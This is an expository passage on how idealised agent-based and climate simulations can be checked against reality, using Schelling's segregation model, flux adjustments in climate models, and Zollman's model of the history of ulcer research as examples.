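Researchers can look for what a rule represents rather than its literal form. Grim and colleagues argue that a mismatch between a simulation and reality counts as a failure only if it is relevant to the model's purpose, and that critics should explain why it is relevant. They also ask modellers to state which parts of a simulation are meant to correspond to reality. In Schelling's model, the claim that people's moves depend on who lives nearby is meant to correspond to reality, but the grid is not. Researchers can check that claim by asking people or by following their moves.

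Modellers don't always agree on which mismatches between a model and the real system are relevant. When climate scientists first joined models of the atmosphere and the ocean in the 1990s, they added an artificial "flux adjustment" to keep the simulated climate realistic. It corresponded to nothing they could look for in the real climate. Some scientists thought it forced the model to produce the desired output, while others defended such devices as a normal part of simulation.

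Zollman's model of scientific communities shows how an idealised rule can become something to look for in a real system. In a 2010 article, he applied the model to research on stomach ulcers, and *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* examines the case again. In the 1950s, a large study found no bacteria in the human stomach, and researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. About 30 years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium now known to be the main cause. Zollman suggested that the mistake might have been less harmful if fewer people had heard about the 1950s study.

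A historian could find out whether researchers who knew of the study stopped looking for bacteria because of it, and whether those who hadn't heard of it carried on. If both groups stopped at the same time, something other than the spread of the result was probably responsible. This comparison is possible even though real doctors didn't run 1,000 trials per round and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

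Some models are so idealised that nobody can derive even a rough check of this kind from them. Frey and Šešelja quote a caricature by the economist Paul Pfleiderer, in which a modeller assumes that alcohol causes no liver disease, drunk driving or any other harm, and concludes that people should drink all day. Such a model establishes a possibility, but one too far from real life to explain anything about actual drinking. A less extreme model may still add to the list of possible explanations for a class of events. To claim that it explains one of those events, the modeller has to name evidence that investigators could look for and might not find.
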